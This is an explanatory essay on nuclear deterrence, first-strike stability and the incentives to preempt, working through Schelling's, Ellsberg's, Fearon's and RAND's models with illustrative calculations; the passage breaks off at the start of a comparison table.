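# Offence-defence balance and first-strike stability: does safety from retaliation invite attack, and what does military AI change?

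## What do retaliation, first strike and stability mean?

Nuclear-armed states restrain one another mainly by threatening to retaliate. Since the 1940s, strategists have asked whether a state that expected to suffer little retaliation would attack more readily, and what its rivals would do if they saw it nearing that position. Military AI has revived these questions because better sensing, cyber operations, missile defence and autonomous weapons might each weaken a state's ability to retaliate.

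In the summer of 1961, during the Berlin crisis, American officials examined a plan for a nuclear first strike on the Soviet Union. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet premier, learned of it early in 1962. According to *Reclaiming Strategic Stability* (Acton, 2013), the news appears to have raised fears that the Americans meant to exploit their advantage, and it helped persuade Khrushchev to send missiles to Cuba. The Soviet Union made this dangerous move after learning how vulnerable it was, while the United States, which held the advantage, did not strike.

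### Punishment, denial and the second strike

Deterrence means persuading an adversary not to act. Deterrence by punishment relies on a penalty that outweighs the attacker's gains, and deterrence by denial relies on convincing the attacker that the attack would fail. The Royal Australian Navy's *Deterrence by Denial* (2025), an annotated bibliography, dates the first definition of the two together to 1960. The political scientist John Mearsheimer, whom the Atlantic Council quotes, says punishment often means "threatening to destroy large portions of an opponent's civilian population and industry". An army that can stop an invasion at the border deters by denial, while a submarine that could destroy the invader's cities a week later deters by punishment, even though it cannot protect the border.

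Deterrence between the large nuclear powers has relied mainly on the threat of punishment, because nobody has had a reliable way to stop a large missile attack. That threat depends on weapons that an enemy may try to destroy before they can be used. An attack with that aim is a first strike. Retaliation with the surviving weapons is a second strike, and a state has a secure second-strike capability if it can absorb a first strike and still do unacceptable damage in return. In a March 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, called this capability the cornerstone of nuclear deterrence, because striking first would be suicidal while both sides have it.

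The size of an arsenal is a poor guide to whether a state has this capability. In 1953 the United States had 1,169 atomic weapons and the Soviet Union had 120, according to Michael Gerson in Colby and Gerson (2013), *Strategic Stability*. But in a war the United States planned to move bombers to crowded overseas bases within Soviet reach. Albert Wohlstetter, an analyst at the RAND Corporation, calculated that 120 bombs, as many as the Soviet Union had, could destroy 75 to 85 per cent of the B-47 bombers sent there.

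Strategists disagreed from the start about what nuclear weapons would be aimed at. In 1946 Bernard Brodie argued that they mainly threatened cities, and that no victory would be worth the retaliation. The same year, William Borden wrote that he expected a "war-between-the-bases" in which each side would attack the other's nuclear forces and leave the cities for later. Strategists now call this counterforce, which means targeting weapons and command systems rather than cities. A first strike makes sense only as counterforce, since an attacker that destroyed cities but left the missiles alone would invite the retaliation it feared. For a second strike, it is enough to be able to hit cities, which are large and do not move. Acton counts early submarine-launched missiles as especially stabilising because they were too inaccurate to hit an enemy's strategic forces.

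Mutual vulnerability, or mutual assured destruction, exists when both sides have a secure second strike. Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, dates its restraining effect on the great powers to the late 1950s. American officials did not at first welcome it. In 1955 a panel under James Killian, the president of MIT, forecast that by the mid-1960s neither country could win by surprise. The panel called this a period of "instability" and urged Eisenhower to put it off as long as possible. By the 1960s Robert McNamara, then defence secretary, was telling the Senate that he was pleased to see the Soviets building forces that could survive an attack, because they would not think of attacking unless they believed themselves vulnerable. He may well have been right about the Soviet Union, but his reasoning assumes that states strike out of fear.

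### The forces that would retaliate

States protect their retaliatory weapons by hardening, hiding or moving them. The numbers below are for January 2026 and come from *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026), a chapter in the yearbook of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute.

| Force | What protects it | Main weakness | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missiles in silos | Hardened structures, quick launch | The enemy knows where each silo is | United States: 400 missiles, one warhead on each |
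| Submarines | Concealment in the ocean | Exposed in port; harder to reach with orders | United States 14 boats, Russia 13, China 6, Britain 4, France 4 |
| Road-mobile launchers | Movement and camouflage | Exposed in garrison, or if an enemy can track them | China: about 130 for its intercontinental missiles |
| Bombers | Dispersal, or take-off on warning; crews can turn back | Exposed on the airfield | United States 65, Russia about 60, China 20 |

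Silos are the easiest of these to find. A single missile with multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicles (MIRVs, warheads that each fly to their own target) could destroy the missiles in as many as ten silos. Kristensen and Korda point out that leaders who expect such an attack may feel pressed to fire before it arrives. Some states instead prepare to launch on warning, which means retaliating after sensors detect an attack but before it lands. China seems to be moving towards this posture. The US Defense Department believes that Chinese satellites can detect a missile launch within 90 seconds and that an alert can reach a command centre in three to four minutes.

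Bombers are vulnerable to much simpler, non-nuclear weapons. Russia had around 67 strategic bombers before 2025, but Ukrainian drones damaged several that year, leaving about 60.

Most strategists regard submarines as the safest part of a nuclear force. Radar barely penetrates seawater, and the search area covers tens of millions of square miles. An attacker that missed even one boat could also face severe retaliation. Kristensen and Korda put the usual load at four or five warheads per missile, so an American submarine with 20 missiles carries 80 to 100 warheads. Britain relies on submarines alone and keeps one at sea at all times, carrying about 40 warheads.

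Most of the larger powers mix these forces because each is vulnerable in a different way. Accurate warheads can destroy a silo but not a submarine that nobody has found, and a breakthrough in tracking submarines would not make silos more vulnerable. An attacker facing a mixed force has to solve several unrelated problems at once. Politics also shapes the mix. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment told 80,000 Hours that the United States has no road-mobile launchers because the public would not accept nuclear missiles on the highway.

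Protecting weapons from attack can create other risks. Sending mobile missiles and submarines out of their bases makes them safer, but Acton warns that it can look like preparation for war and raise the chance of an accidental or unauthorised launch. A submarine meant for retaliation may also look like a threat of attack to the country it approaches. In August 1978 two Soviet missile submarines came unusually close to the American east coast, which would have given their missiles a short flight. The United States raised the alert level at five bomber bases and then dispersed the aircraft.

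All these forces depend on nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), which consists of the sensors, people and links that detect an attack, decide on a response and transmit the order. A submarine that survives an attack may not deter anyone if its crew cannot receive orders from their government.

### Three routes to escaping retaliation

Lalwani describes three ways a state could undermine a rival's second strike. It could destroy the whole arsenal in what strategists call a "splendid first strike", which requires locating every submarine and mobile launcher. It could disable the command network, so the order to launch is never given or never arrives. Or it could build missile defences good enough to stop the missiles the rival fires.

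The effects of these routes multiply. In an invented case, a state has 200 warheads and a first strike destroys 90 per cent of them, leaving 20. If broken communications keep half of those from launching, 10 fly, and a shield that stops 80 per cent of them lets 2 through. The shield alone would have let 40 through. This is why Acton treats precise conventional weapons and missile defences together. Potential adversaries of the United States worry that the weapons would destroy most of their forces on the ground and the defences would "mop up" the rest. The result is also sensitive to small errors. If the first strike destroys 80 per cent instead of 90, 4 warheads get through instead of 2, and the attacker learns which figure was right only after striking.

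An actor has immunity from retaliation, at least in its own estimation, if it expects little or no damage in return for an attack. Immunity can be gained in several ways, which work in different circumstances. Destroying the opponent's weapons on the ground works only for the side that moves first, and cutting the opponent's command links works only before the launch order has gone out. A shield that could stop a full-scale attack would protect its owner whoever started the war, but a weaker shield that could stop only the few weapons left after a first strike protects only an owner that has struck first. So two states may both feel safe from retaliation, while only one of them is under pressure to strike first.

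An attacker might also escape retaliation even if the victim has enough nuclear weapons left to retaliate. The *Introduction* to a 2026 roundtable on emerging technologies in the *Texas National Security Review* raises the possibility that an attacker would use only non-nuclear weapons against nuclear forces, betting that the victim would hesitate to respond with nuclear ones.

### Preemptive, preventive and opportunistic attack

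A state may strike first for several reasons, and the remedy for one may do nothing about another.

A preemptive attack is one that a state makes because it believes its opponent is about to attack. Eisenhower's war plans in the 1950s depended on preemption because his bombers were vulnerable on their airfields. He meant to launch them on warning of a Soviet attack and destroy the Soviet bombers first. He said that a force that stayed on the ground "might never get off". He also told a group of congressmen that if he waited for Congress before acting, they would start impeachment proceedings.

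A state launches a preventive attack when no enemy attack is imminent but it expects the balance of power to worsen and prefers to fight now. NSC-68, an American policy paper of 1950, ruled out such an attack on the Soviet Union as "generally unacceptable to Americans". The *Introduction* cites Operation Midnight Hammer, the 2025 American attack on Iranian nuclear facilities, for its use of cyber capabilities. That operation was closer to a preventive attack, because Iran had no nuclear weapon to fire and the target was a programme that might have led to one.

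An opportunistic attacker strikes for gain because it expects to lose little, not because it fears an imminent attack or a later decline. NSC-68 also warned that once the Kremlin judged that a surprise attack could cancel American atomic superiority, it "might be tempted to strike swiftly and with stealth". No such attack came, so the example shows only that opportunistic attack was feared.

In practice observers find the motives hard to tell apart. In November 1950 the CIA suggested that Moscow might provoke a war when its relative strength peaked, which the agency expected in about 1952. An attack timed to come before a decline is preventive, whereas NSC-68, written the same year, described a Soviet Union tempted by an opportunity to attack. The motive matters because reassurance may calm a state that expects to be attacked, but it gives an opportunist no reason to hold back. Forces that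 can survive a first strike help in both cases, since they let their owner wait and leave an attacker with less to gain.

### What "stability" covers

Thomas Schelling, the economist and nuclear strategist, recalls in his foreword to Colby and Gerson that the word came from elementary physics. A stable equilibrium recovers after a disturbance and an unstable one falls apart. Agreement on the meaning has not lasted. Acton borrows from Edward Warner, who represented the US defence secretary at the New START arms-control talks, a list of the senses in which people now use "strategic stability":

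- narrowly, the absence of incentives to use nuclear weapons first (crisis stability) or to build up a nuclear force (arms-race stability);
- more broadly, the absence of armed conflict between nuclear-armed states;
- most broadly, a region or a world in which states enjoy peaceful and harmonious relations.

Broad senses of "stability" are of little use here, because under them almost anything that worsens relations between states would count as destabilising. First-strike stability is the condition in which neither side, in a crisis, sees the other as having a reason to strike first. Many authors call the same condition crisis stability, but Acton distinguishes the two. For him, first-strike stability concerns features of the hardware, such as the hardness of silos and the accuracy of missiles. It is necessary for crisis stability but not sufficient, because panic, bad advice or a misread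 signal could still lead to a launch. The offence-defence balance is a separate concept, which concerns how much an attacker must spend to overcome what a defender spends.

Arms-race stability plays out over years rather than hours. Acton argues that it is the same phenomenon as crisis stability at a slower speed: a state that fears a first strike may fire within minutes, put its forces on alert within days, move missiles abroad within months, as the Soviet Union did in Cuba, or build new ones over years. There are signs of the slower version now. Kristensen and Korda estimate that usable warheads worldwide rose by roughly 130 during 2025, to about 9,745, and they name the wish to keep a secure second strike as perhaps the main motive for modernising arsenals. It is not the only motive, since the Soviet Union kept building long after it could be sure of retaliating.

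Acton's own definition is narrower than any of Warner's. He calls deterrence between two states stable when neither has a reason, real or imagined, to enlarge, move, alert or fire its forces out of fear that the other will use nuclear weapons first in a crisis. This definition usefully isolates one mechanism, but Acton acknowledges that it leaves out cases such as a weak state using nuclear weapons to stop a conventional invasion. It also leaves out the motive of an opportunist that is safe from retaliation. Such a state could strike without fearing anyone, and under this definition only its victim's fear would count as instability. The question of whether safety invites attack therefore needs the wider test of whether either side has any reason to strike first.

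Some strategists doubt that stability deserves so much attention. Stephen Prowse and Albert Wohlstetter objected in 1988 that this focus wrongly assumes countries attack mainly because they misunderstand the other side's intentions. Acton replies that nobody claimed this was the main cause, and that the aim is to keep fear from leading to nuclear use in a crisis that began for other reasons. A harder objection comes from advocates of damage limitation, which means using counterforce strikes, missile defence or civil defence to reduce the harm one would suffer in a nuclear war. During the Cold War they argued that Moscow would be less likely to invade Western Europe if it believed the United States could come through a nuclear war relatively unscathed. They accepted that this would somewhat raise the risk of Soviet preemption, but expected the total risk of nuclear war to fall.

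## Why might an actor safe from retaliation strike first?

According to the argument that safety invites attack, an actor wants something that an attack could secure, such as territory or the destruction of a rival's arsenal, but holds back mainly because it expects retaliation. Safety from retaliation removes that deterrent, so attacking becomes more attractive.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a paper mainly about the race to build artificial general intelligence, includes a small model of a nuclear standoff that puts this argument into symbols. Let V be the value of what a successful first strike would win, π the probability that the strike disarms the enemy, D the damage from retaliation if it does not, and I the up-front cost of attacking. If waiting costs nothing, a first strike pays only when the prize is worth more than

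V* = (I + (1 − π)D) / π

Suppose an attacker would lose 1,000 units of value to retaliation and 10 to the attack itself. With an even chance of disarming the enemy, the prize must be worth 1,020 to justify attacking. With a 90 per cent chance it need be worth only about 122, and with a 99 per cent chance about 20. A better chance of disarming the enemy therefore makes attack more attractive, but the attacker needs to be very confident of success when retaliation would be catastrophic. If the loss from retaliation were 100,000, even a 99 per cent chance would require a prize of about 1,020.

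The argument that safety from retaliation invites attack assumes that an actor sees something to gain by attacking, and not every actor does. The mathematician John von Neumann held that the United States should attack the Soviet Union at once. Field (2014), in *Schelling, von Neumann, and the Event that Didn't Occur*, traces his reasoning to the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by attacking whatever the other does. Amadae (2015), in *Deterrence*, objects that this model assumes each side would most like to attack a rival that stays peaceful. The model does not describe a government that prefers peace even to a successful surprise attack, and such a government gains no new reason to strike when it stops fearing retaliation.

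Governments also hold back for reasons other than fear of retaliation. According to Field, Truman and Eisenhower both seriously considered a preventive or preemptive nuclear attack, and the idea had support well beyond the fringe, yet neither president would approve an unprovoked surprise attack. Field concludes that people are less purely self-interested than von Neumann's logic requires. That is probably part of the explanation, but neither president ever had the option of attacking without risk. American planners could not count on destroying every Soviet bomber, and a war would have exposed Western Europe to the Soviet army.

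An actor can only estimate its safety from retaliation until it attacks. Wohlstetter (1958), in *The Delicate Balance of Terror*, thought it wishful to expect this uncertainty to deter an attack. He warned Western analysts not to confuse their own uncertainty with that of Soviet planners, because an attacker can watch the defender's forces continually and choose the time and circumstances that suit it best. The decision to strike depends on the attacker's confidence, which may be misplaced.

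An actor that could attack safely might not need to. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling (1960) describes strategy as the exploitation of potential force and compares war to a strike by employees, where the threat alone may succeed. A rival that knows it cannot retaliate has good reason to give way to a threat. Safety from retaliation might therefore lead to harsher demands rather than more attacks.

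### How likely must an enemy attack be?

An actor that wants nothing from its rival may still strike first if it expects to be hit. Suppose that peace costs nothing, that striking first costs C1, and that being struck first costs C2, which is larger. If the actor waits, and believes that the enemy will attack with probability q, its expected cost is q × C2. If it strikes, it pays C1. So it does better by striking when

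q > C1/C2

If an actor loses 60 by striking first and 80 by being struck first, it strikes only if it thinks an enemy attack is more than 75 per cent likely. If the loss from striking first falls to 20, it strikes if it thinks an attack is more than 25 per cent likely.

Daniel Ellsberg (1960) derived this threshold in *The Crude Analysis of Strategic Choices* and called it the "critical risk". His version is slightly more general because it gives peace a cost, P, which makes the threshold (C1 − P)/(C2 − P). If C1 and C2 are still 60 and 80, raising P from 0 to 40 lowers the threshold from 75 to 50 per cent. The costs Ellsberg had in mind included losses in a limited war, uprisings at home and the decay of alliances. Wohlstetter had already argued that a Soviet government facing disastrous defeat in a peripheral war, or revolt among its satellites, might sensibly regard a surprise attack as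 the smaller risk.

Ellsberg used the threshold to criticise an American plan to station intermediate-range missiles in Europe. The missiles were unprotected, fixed in place and slow to launch. A well-planned Soviet attack could destroy most of them, so they would add little to American retaliation, but all of them would be available for an American first strike. Soviet losses from being struck first (C2) would therefore rise sharply, while Soviet losses from striking first (C1) would hardly change. To use invented numbers, if C2 rose from 80 to 120 and C1 stayed at 60, the Soviet threshold would fall from 75 to 50 per cent. The American threshold would also fall, because the missiles would make an American first strike more effective. The missiles could therefore make both governments readier to attack, even though they appeared to strengthen deterrence.

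Each government has to judge q for itself. *Out of the Loop Again* (2025) recounts that the Soviet Union wrote a computer program, VRYAN, to assess the risk of an American first strike. The formula assumes that an actor which decides to strike will succeed in striking first. In a real crisis both sides might fire at once, and a government that doubted it could fire first would find preemption less appealing.

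### Two kinds of immunity

The threshold shows why immunity that depends on striking first is more dangerous than immunity that holds no matter who starts the war. The figures in this table are invented, and the last column gives how much loss the actor expects to avoid by striking first if it thinks an enemy attack is 50 per cent likely.

| Position of the actor | C1 | C2 | Threshold | Expected saving from striking |
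|---|---|---|---|---|
| No immunity | 90 | 100 | 90% | −40 |
| Immune only if it strikes first | 10 | 100 | 10% | 40 |
| Immune whoever strikes first | 5 | 5 | 100% | −2.5 |

If an actor is safe from retaliation only when it strikes first, C1 (the harm it suffers if it strikes first) falls, but C2 (the harm it suffers if the enemy does) stays high. Because waiting too long would ruin it, even a modest suspicion that the enemy will attack becomes a reason to strike.

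Immunity that holds whoever strikes first lowers both C1 and C2. An actor with this immunity can wait out a crisis, check an ambiguous warning and absorb an attack if one comes, so it has almost no reason to preempt. When both costs are small, the amount the actor could save by striking first is a better guide to the pressure to strike than the ratio C1/C2. Costs of 2 and 4 give the same 50 per cent threshold as costs of 50 and 100, but the actor could save at most 2 in the first case and at most 50 in the second.

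Now suppose that a first strike would also win a prize worth 20. The actor without immunity would still lose 70 by attacking a peaceful rival. The actor that is immune only if it strikes first would gain 10, and the actor that is immune in any case would gain 15. Both immune actors would now attack a rival they knew to be harmless. Unconditional immunity thus removes fear as a motive but not the desire for gain, which the actor may pursue through coercion instead of attack. Conditional immunity is worse for stability because it leaves both motives in place.

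### The householder and the burglar

Schelling used the example of a burglary to show how two people's fear of each other can escalate. A householder hears a noise at night, goes downstairs with a gun and meets a burglar who also has one. Both may want the burglar just to leave. But the burglar may think the householder is about to shoot, or that the householder expects him to shoot, and so on. Either man might then fire in self-defence at someone who meant him no harm.

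Schelling examined whether mutual suspicion could lead two rational opponents into war. He gave peace a value of 1 for each side, a successful surprise attack 0.5, a simultaneous attack 0, and being caught by surprise −0.5. He then added a fixed chance, known to both, that each side would attack irrationally or by mistake. If the chance was 20 per cent on each side, both accepted the risk and held back. If it was 80 per cent on one side and 20 per cent on the other, the steadier side attacked in self-defence, and the other, foreseeing this, attacked too. With these payoffs, the threshold was 50 per cent. Extra layers of suspicion did not lead to an attack below that figure and were not needed to cause one above it.

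In this model, at least, Schelling starts from payoffs that rank peace above a successful surprise attack, and the prisoner's dilemma appears only when the risk of an irrational attack is high enough. This is evidence against Amadae's claim that he modelled the nuclear standoff as a prisoner's dilemma and so made the wish to exploit a peaceful rival seem normal.

Schelling found that danger could spiral when the opponents were nervous. If each man's fright makes him more likely to shoot, and each can see the other's fright, the danger grows. He then showed that a calm government could behave in much the same way through its warning system. Any such system can miss a real attack or mistake a flock of birds for one. A government that becomes more afraid of attack will accept weaker evidence before it responds, which makes it more likely to launch by mistake. Its rival is then in greater danger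 and accepts weaker evidence too.

Whether this process settles depends on how strongly each side reacts. Suppose each side raises its own risk of a mistaken attack by half of any rise it sees in the other's. An initial one-point rise on one side then grows to about 1.3 points, and the other side's risk rises by about 0.7. If each side reacts by nine-tenths instead of half, the final rises are about 5.3 and 4.7 points. If each reacts by the full amount or more, the process never settles.

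The model grew out of concern about surprise attack in the late 1950s. By October 1957 the American air force was placing up to a third of its bombers on fifteen-minute alert so that a surprise attack could not catch them on the ground. Wilson (2019), in *Keynes Goes Nuclear*, describes a briefing the following April at which John Foster Dulles, the secretary of state, asked whether the Soviet Union might mistake bombers launched on a false alarm for a real attack. Schelling took up the subject at about this time. Although he is famous as a game theorist, Wilson shows that he borrowed his treatment of stability from the Keynesian models of national income he had studied in the 1940s. In those models, spending raises income, which raises spending again, and economists ask whether the system settles. Wilson therefore argues that stability was not a discovery about the logic of rational deterrence,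 and that Wohlstetter and others applied the word to policies for protecting bombers that they had worked out years earlier.

A model's origin does not make it wrong. Schelling also showed that the resting point is still an equilibrium when the players cannot observe each other's settings. But Wilson has found a real limit, because the claim that the system recovers from a shock depends on each side continuing to adjust to what it sees without anticipating the other's next move.

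Later theorists have disagreed about whether fear alone can start a war between rational states. James Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, considers two states that would each attack only if they expected the other to. He thinks communication should easily solve their problem, and he cites Robert Powell's finding that no spiral of reciprocal fear arises between rational adversaries. Baliga and Sjöström (2024), in *Causes of War*, assume that governments do not know each other's motives, and conclude that fear can then spread until it causes war. Suppose there is a 5 per cent chance that a rival is a committed aggressor. Some governments will attack rather than accept that risk. Everyone must now count them as dangerous too, which might raise the risk to 10 per cent and lead more governments to attack. Under some conditions this continues until every government attacks, including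 those that wanted only security.

The disagreement is mostly about what the two sides know. Schelling's steady result requires both to know the basic risk of attack, which is what they are least likely to know in a crisis. Psychology may move real crises further from that result. Pauly and McDermott (2023), in *The Psychology of Nuclear Brinkmanship*, trace the risks of nuclear crises to accidents and to leaders' control of themselves and others, which fits the nervous householder better than the calculating one.

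### Safe weapons and exposed cities

If reciprocal fear comes from the advantage of striking first, the remedy is to remove that advantage. Schelling calls a nuclear balance stable only when neither side can, by attacking first, destroy the other's ability to strike back. Two gunfighters who each had to draw first to survive would be quick to shoot, but neither would gain by hurrying if both were sure of living long enough to return fire.

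This led him to the uncomfortable conclusion that measures against surprise attack should protect weapons and not people. A missile that can destroy a city but cannot hit a protected missile gives its owner no reason to fire first, so he regarded it as profoundly defensive. He suggested that Americans should perhaps find it reassuring if Soviet missile submarines were as hard to find as American ones. McNamara later told the Senate much the same. He compared the arrangement to the old practice of exchanging hostages, with each country's population as security for its good behaviour.

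A country that shelters its people well enough would suffer less in any war it started, so its rival's surviving weapons would no longer deter it. The rival may also suspect that it built the shelters for this reason. Schelling's conclusion that leaving populations unprotected promotes stability depends on deterrence holding. If a war began anyway, by accident or through madness, more people would die because they had no shelter.

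Schelling's reasoning could even favour larger arsenals. Suppose a country needs 100 surviving missiles to deter an attack, and each enemy missile has an even chance of destroying one of them. An enemy facing 200 missiles must fire a little over 200 to bring the survivors below 100. It must fire more than 800 against 400 missiles, and more than 2,400 against 800. The number of missiles the attacker needs grows faster than the defender's arsenal, so a small amount of cheating or a short lead in an arms race matters less when both arsenals are large. Schelling warned that this sketch was too simplified to be a strong argument for arms races.

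Wohlstetter showed that nuclear weapons are hard to protect from attack. In 1958 most Western commentators assumed that nuclear weapons automatically deterred aggression. One journalist wrote that ten American hydrogen bombs on ten obsolete bombers would make aggression foolish even for an enemy with 10,000 missiles. Wohlstetter calculated that even if the ten bombers were in strong shelters at separate bases, each would have about one chance in a million of surviving an attack on that scale.

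He set out six hurdles that a retaliatory force must clear:

- operate in peacetime at a bearable cost, without accidents or dangerous false alarms;
- survive the attack;
- make the decision to retaliate and communicate it;
- reach enemy territory with enough fuel;
- get past fighters and missile defences;
- destroy the target in spite of shelters and evacuation.

A retaliatory force has to clear all of these hurdles. If it had an 80 per cent chance at each of the five that come after an attack, only about a third of it would do its job. Solving one problem can also worsen another. For example, a missile small enough to move around carries fewer decoys. Wohlstetter estimated that a missile costing $16 million might eliminate a bomber squadron that cost half a billion dollars over five years, a ratio of about ten to one in the attacker's favour after allowing for misses. He also thought a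 damaged attacker might not consider itself the loser, since Russia had recovered from more than 20 million deaths in the Second World War.

Wohlstetter's warning that the United States might at times in the 1960s be unable to deter an attack looks too gloomy in hindsight. By the end of that decade, as Amadae notes, both superpowers had powerful weapons that could withstand a first strike. *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (2019) adds that the threat of mutual destruction eventually led both to reduce the role of preemption in their war plans. Wohlstetter could fairly reply that this outcome took the sustained effort he had asked for. His argument that a secure second strike has to be maintained, because an opponent will keep looking for its weakest point, still holds.

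### Why the vulnerable side may move first

Suppose that country A becomes able to destroy nearly all of country B's missiles on the ground. B may then feel more urgency than A to strike first. B would lose more by waiting, so its C2 rises, and it has reason to think an attack more likely, so its q rises too. If B's cost of being struck first rises from 100 to 150 while its cost of striking first stays at 90, its threshold for striking first falls from 90 to 60 per cent. Schelling noted that if one country has too great a capacity for surprise attack, its enemy may strike first to avoid losing its weapons.

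B gains by preempting only if its attack would reduce the harm it suffers. If B's missiles could destroy many of A's weapons or disrupt A's command system, it might make sense to fire them before A can destroy them. If A's weapons are safely at sea, or A has a shield that would stop even a full-scale attack, B will suffer about as much whether it strikes or waits. C1 and C2 are then almost equal, and the threshold is close to 100 per cent. The pressure to preempt is therefore greatest when each side's forces are vulnerable to the other's. An outclassed country has little reason to preempt, though it might have attacked earlier, before its rival's advantage was complete.

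B also has alternatives to attacking. It can disperse its missiles, prepare to launch on warning, or arrange for retaliation to happen even if its leaders are dead. According to *Out of the Loop Again*, states that fear an attack on their command systems can adopt automated systems like the Soviet Dead Hand to help ensure retaliation. Such measures again expose A to retaliation if it strikes first, though they increase the danger from false alarms. In *Meteors, Mischief, and War* (1960), an article on the Air & Space Forces Association's site, Schelling called instead for forces that can survive an attack and so "do not have to go off like a match in a fireworks factory".

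The stronger side can also help, out of self-interest. Schelling imagines two distrustful partners who keep separate padlocks on a shared vault. If one cannot afford a padlock, the other should buy him one, because otherwise they cannot do business. Similarly, a country that does not intend to attack may benefit from paying to improve its rival's warning system, or from visibly giving up some of its own ability to attack by surprise.

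### Why fight when the weaker side could concede?

The argument that safety invites attack is incomplete, because an actor immune from retaliation might gain from war but gain more from a settlement. Fearon's theory of war starts from the puzzle of why states fight when both could do better by settling. In a simple example, two states are dividing $100. Either can go to war, which costs each of them $20 and gives each an even chance of taking everything. War is therefore worth an average of $30 to each side ($50 minus $20), so both prefer any division that gives each more than $30.

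If the first state is immune, war costs it nothing. War is then worth $50 to it and still worth $30 to its rival, so the two can agree on any division that gives the immune state between $50 and $70. If immunity also raises its chance of winning to 75 per cent, that range moves to between $75 and $95. The immune state can demand much more, but its rival's war costs are enough to ensure that there is still a bargain both prefer to war. In this model, immunity therefore changes what each state gets but does not explain why they would fight.

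Fearon accepts two main explanations for why rational states miss such bargains. One is that each side has private information about its strength or its willingness to fight, and an incentive to misrepresent it. Immunity can make this problem worse. Suppose two states are evenly matched, and one must decide how much to demand without knowing whether war would cost its rival $10 or $40, which are equally likely. The rival would accept a demand for $60 in either case, but it would accept a demand for $90 only if its cost were $40, and would otherwise fight. If war would cost the first state $30, demanding $90 is worth $55 on average, so it demands $60 and avoids war. If the first state is immune and war would cost it nothing, demanding $90 is worth $70 on average, so it demands $90 and fights half the time. Baliga and Sjöström describe the same trade-off between a larger reward and a greater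 risk of war, including cases in which a state seizes territory and dares its opponent to respond. This is probably the best version of the argument that safety invites attack, because it doesn't assume that leaders are irrational or want war for its own sake.

Fearon's other explanation is that states may be unable to trust each other to keep a bargain. He pictures two gunslingers who both prefer peace to a gunfight, but who would each most like to kill the other by stealth, "facing no risk of retaliation". Without a sheriff, neither can believe the other's promise not to attack. In his model, no division is safe from attack if going first improves a state's chance of winning by more than the two sides' combined costs of war, as a share of what is at stake. For example, if war costs each side $20 in a dispute over $100, no division is safe when a state would win 80 per cent of the time by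 attacking and only 20 per cent by defending, because the 60-point difference exceeds the combined costs of 40 per cent. If going first only makes the war cheaper for the attacker, the range of possible bargains shrinks, but states can still believe each other's promises. Powell (2006) finds that the same mechanism, a large and rapid shift in the distribution of power, lies behind both preemptive and preventive wars.

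Fearon doubts that the advantage of attacking first often makes peace impossible by itself. It cannot have done so in 1914, because the European powers had been at peace with the same weapons until that July. He thinks such advantages more often narrow the range of agreements both sides would accept, which makes other disputes harder to settle.

The need for secrecy can prevent a peaceful settlement. Before the Russo-Japanese War of 1904, Japan offered Russia repeated compromises, and Russian leaders refused them partly because they did not believe Japan would dare to attack. Japan knew from good intelligence that its chances were better than the Russians supposed, but it could not prove this without revealing how it planned to win, which would have made winning less likely. A state that had found a way to disable a rival's nuclear forces would face the same difficulty. Any convincing demonstration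 would help the rival repair the weakness, so the advantage would be easier to use in an attack than in a negotiation.

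## How can the pressure to strike first be measured?

Analysts can estimate the threshold C1/C2 for real forces by working out how many weapons would survive a first strike and how much damage those weapons would do. In the late 1980s Glenn Kent, a retired air force general at the RAND Corporation, did this for the American and Soviet arsenals with research assistants Randall DeValk and David Thaler.

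In his 2008 RAND memoir, *Thinking About America's Defense*, Kent criticizes the usual test of deterrence for ignoring the fear of being struck first, which could affect leaders on both sides. Analysts compared what the Soviet Union would lose by attacking with what it would lose by doing nothing, which they counted as zero, so deterrence always looked strong.

### The RAND index

The team began with the best first strike available to each side. An attacker would choose targets by how much it gained per warhead. Submarines in port came first, then bombers on the ground, then missiles in silos. Attacks on the areas where submarines patrol came last, and they gained so little that the attacker might do better to keep those warheads. The calculation gives the number of warheads the victim has left to retaliate with and the number the attacker has left for other targets.

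Kent then converted warheads into damage to what each country valued, such as its population, war industries and leadership. The first warheads do the most harm because they go to the richest targets. He estimated that 2,000 warheads would destroy 80 per cent of what the United States valued but only about 55 per cent of what the Soviet Union valued, because Soviet assets were more spread out. The cost of a war to either side is

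cost = damage suffered + 0.3 × (1 − damage inflicted)

The second term represents the wish to hurt the enemy. Kent gave it a weight of only 0.3 because he expected governments to care more about their own losses. If each side destroys 70 per cent of what the other values, the cost to each is 0.70 + 0.3 × 0.30, or 0.79.

Each side has one cost if it strikes first (C1) and another if it strikes second (C2). The index multiplies the two sides' ratios:

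index = (American C1/C2) × (Soviet C1/C2)

If neither side can reduce its losses by striking first, both ratios are 1 and so is the index. If either side could avoid all losses by striking first, the index is 0. Because the ratios are multiplied, a strong temptation on either side lowers the index, but the index doesn't show which side is tempted. An index of 0.36 could come from two ratios of 0.6, or from one of 0.9 and one of 0.4, in which case only one government is under much pressure.

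### A worked example

Kent's team worked through detailed lists of forces. A simpler version, by Canavan (1997), in *Costs of Strikes Between Vulnerable Missile Forces*, needs only a few equations because both sides have identical arsenals. Each side has M missiles carrying m warheads each. The attacker aims a fraction f of its warheads at the enemy's missiles and the rest at "value targets", and each warhead has a probability p of destroying the missile it is aimed at. Then

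F = (1 − f)mM

S = mM(1 − p)^(fm)

F is the number of warheads that the first strike lands on value targets. Each enemy missile faces fm warheads on average, so a fraction (1 − p)^(fm) of the missiles survives, and S is the number of warheads those missiles carry. All of them go to the attacker's value targets in retaliation. The costs are

C1 = (1 − e^(−kS) + Le^(−kF)) / (1 + L)

C2 = (1 − e^(−kF) + Le^(−kS)) / (1 + L)

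Here 1/k is the number of value targets on each side, and L is the weight a government puts on harming the other side. The term 1 − e^(−kS) is the share of the attacker's value that retaliation destroys, and e^(−kF) is the share of the victim's value that survives the first strike. Dividing by 1 + L keeps both costs between 0 and 1.

Suppose each side has 1,000 value targets and 1,000 missiles with three warheads each, and L is 0.5. The attacker aims 70 per cent of its warheads at missiles, roughly the share Canavan found best for an attacker with three-warhead missiles. If p is 0.6, about 15 per cent of the victim's missiles survive. The attacker lands 900 warheads on value targets and receives 438 in return, so it loses 35 per cent of what it values and the victim loses 59 per cent.

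The table compares this case with three others. All the figures are illustrations, not estimates of any real force.

| Forces on each side | F | S | C1 | C2 | C1/C2 |
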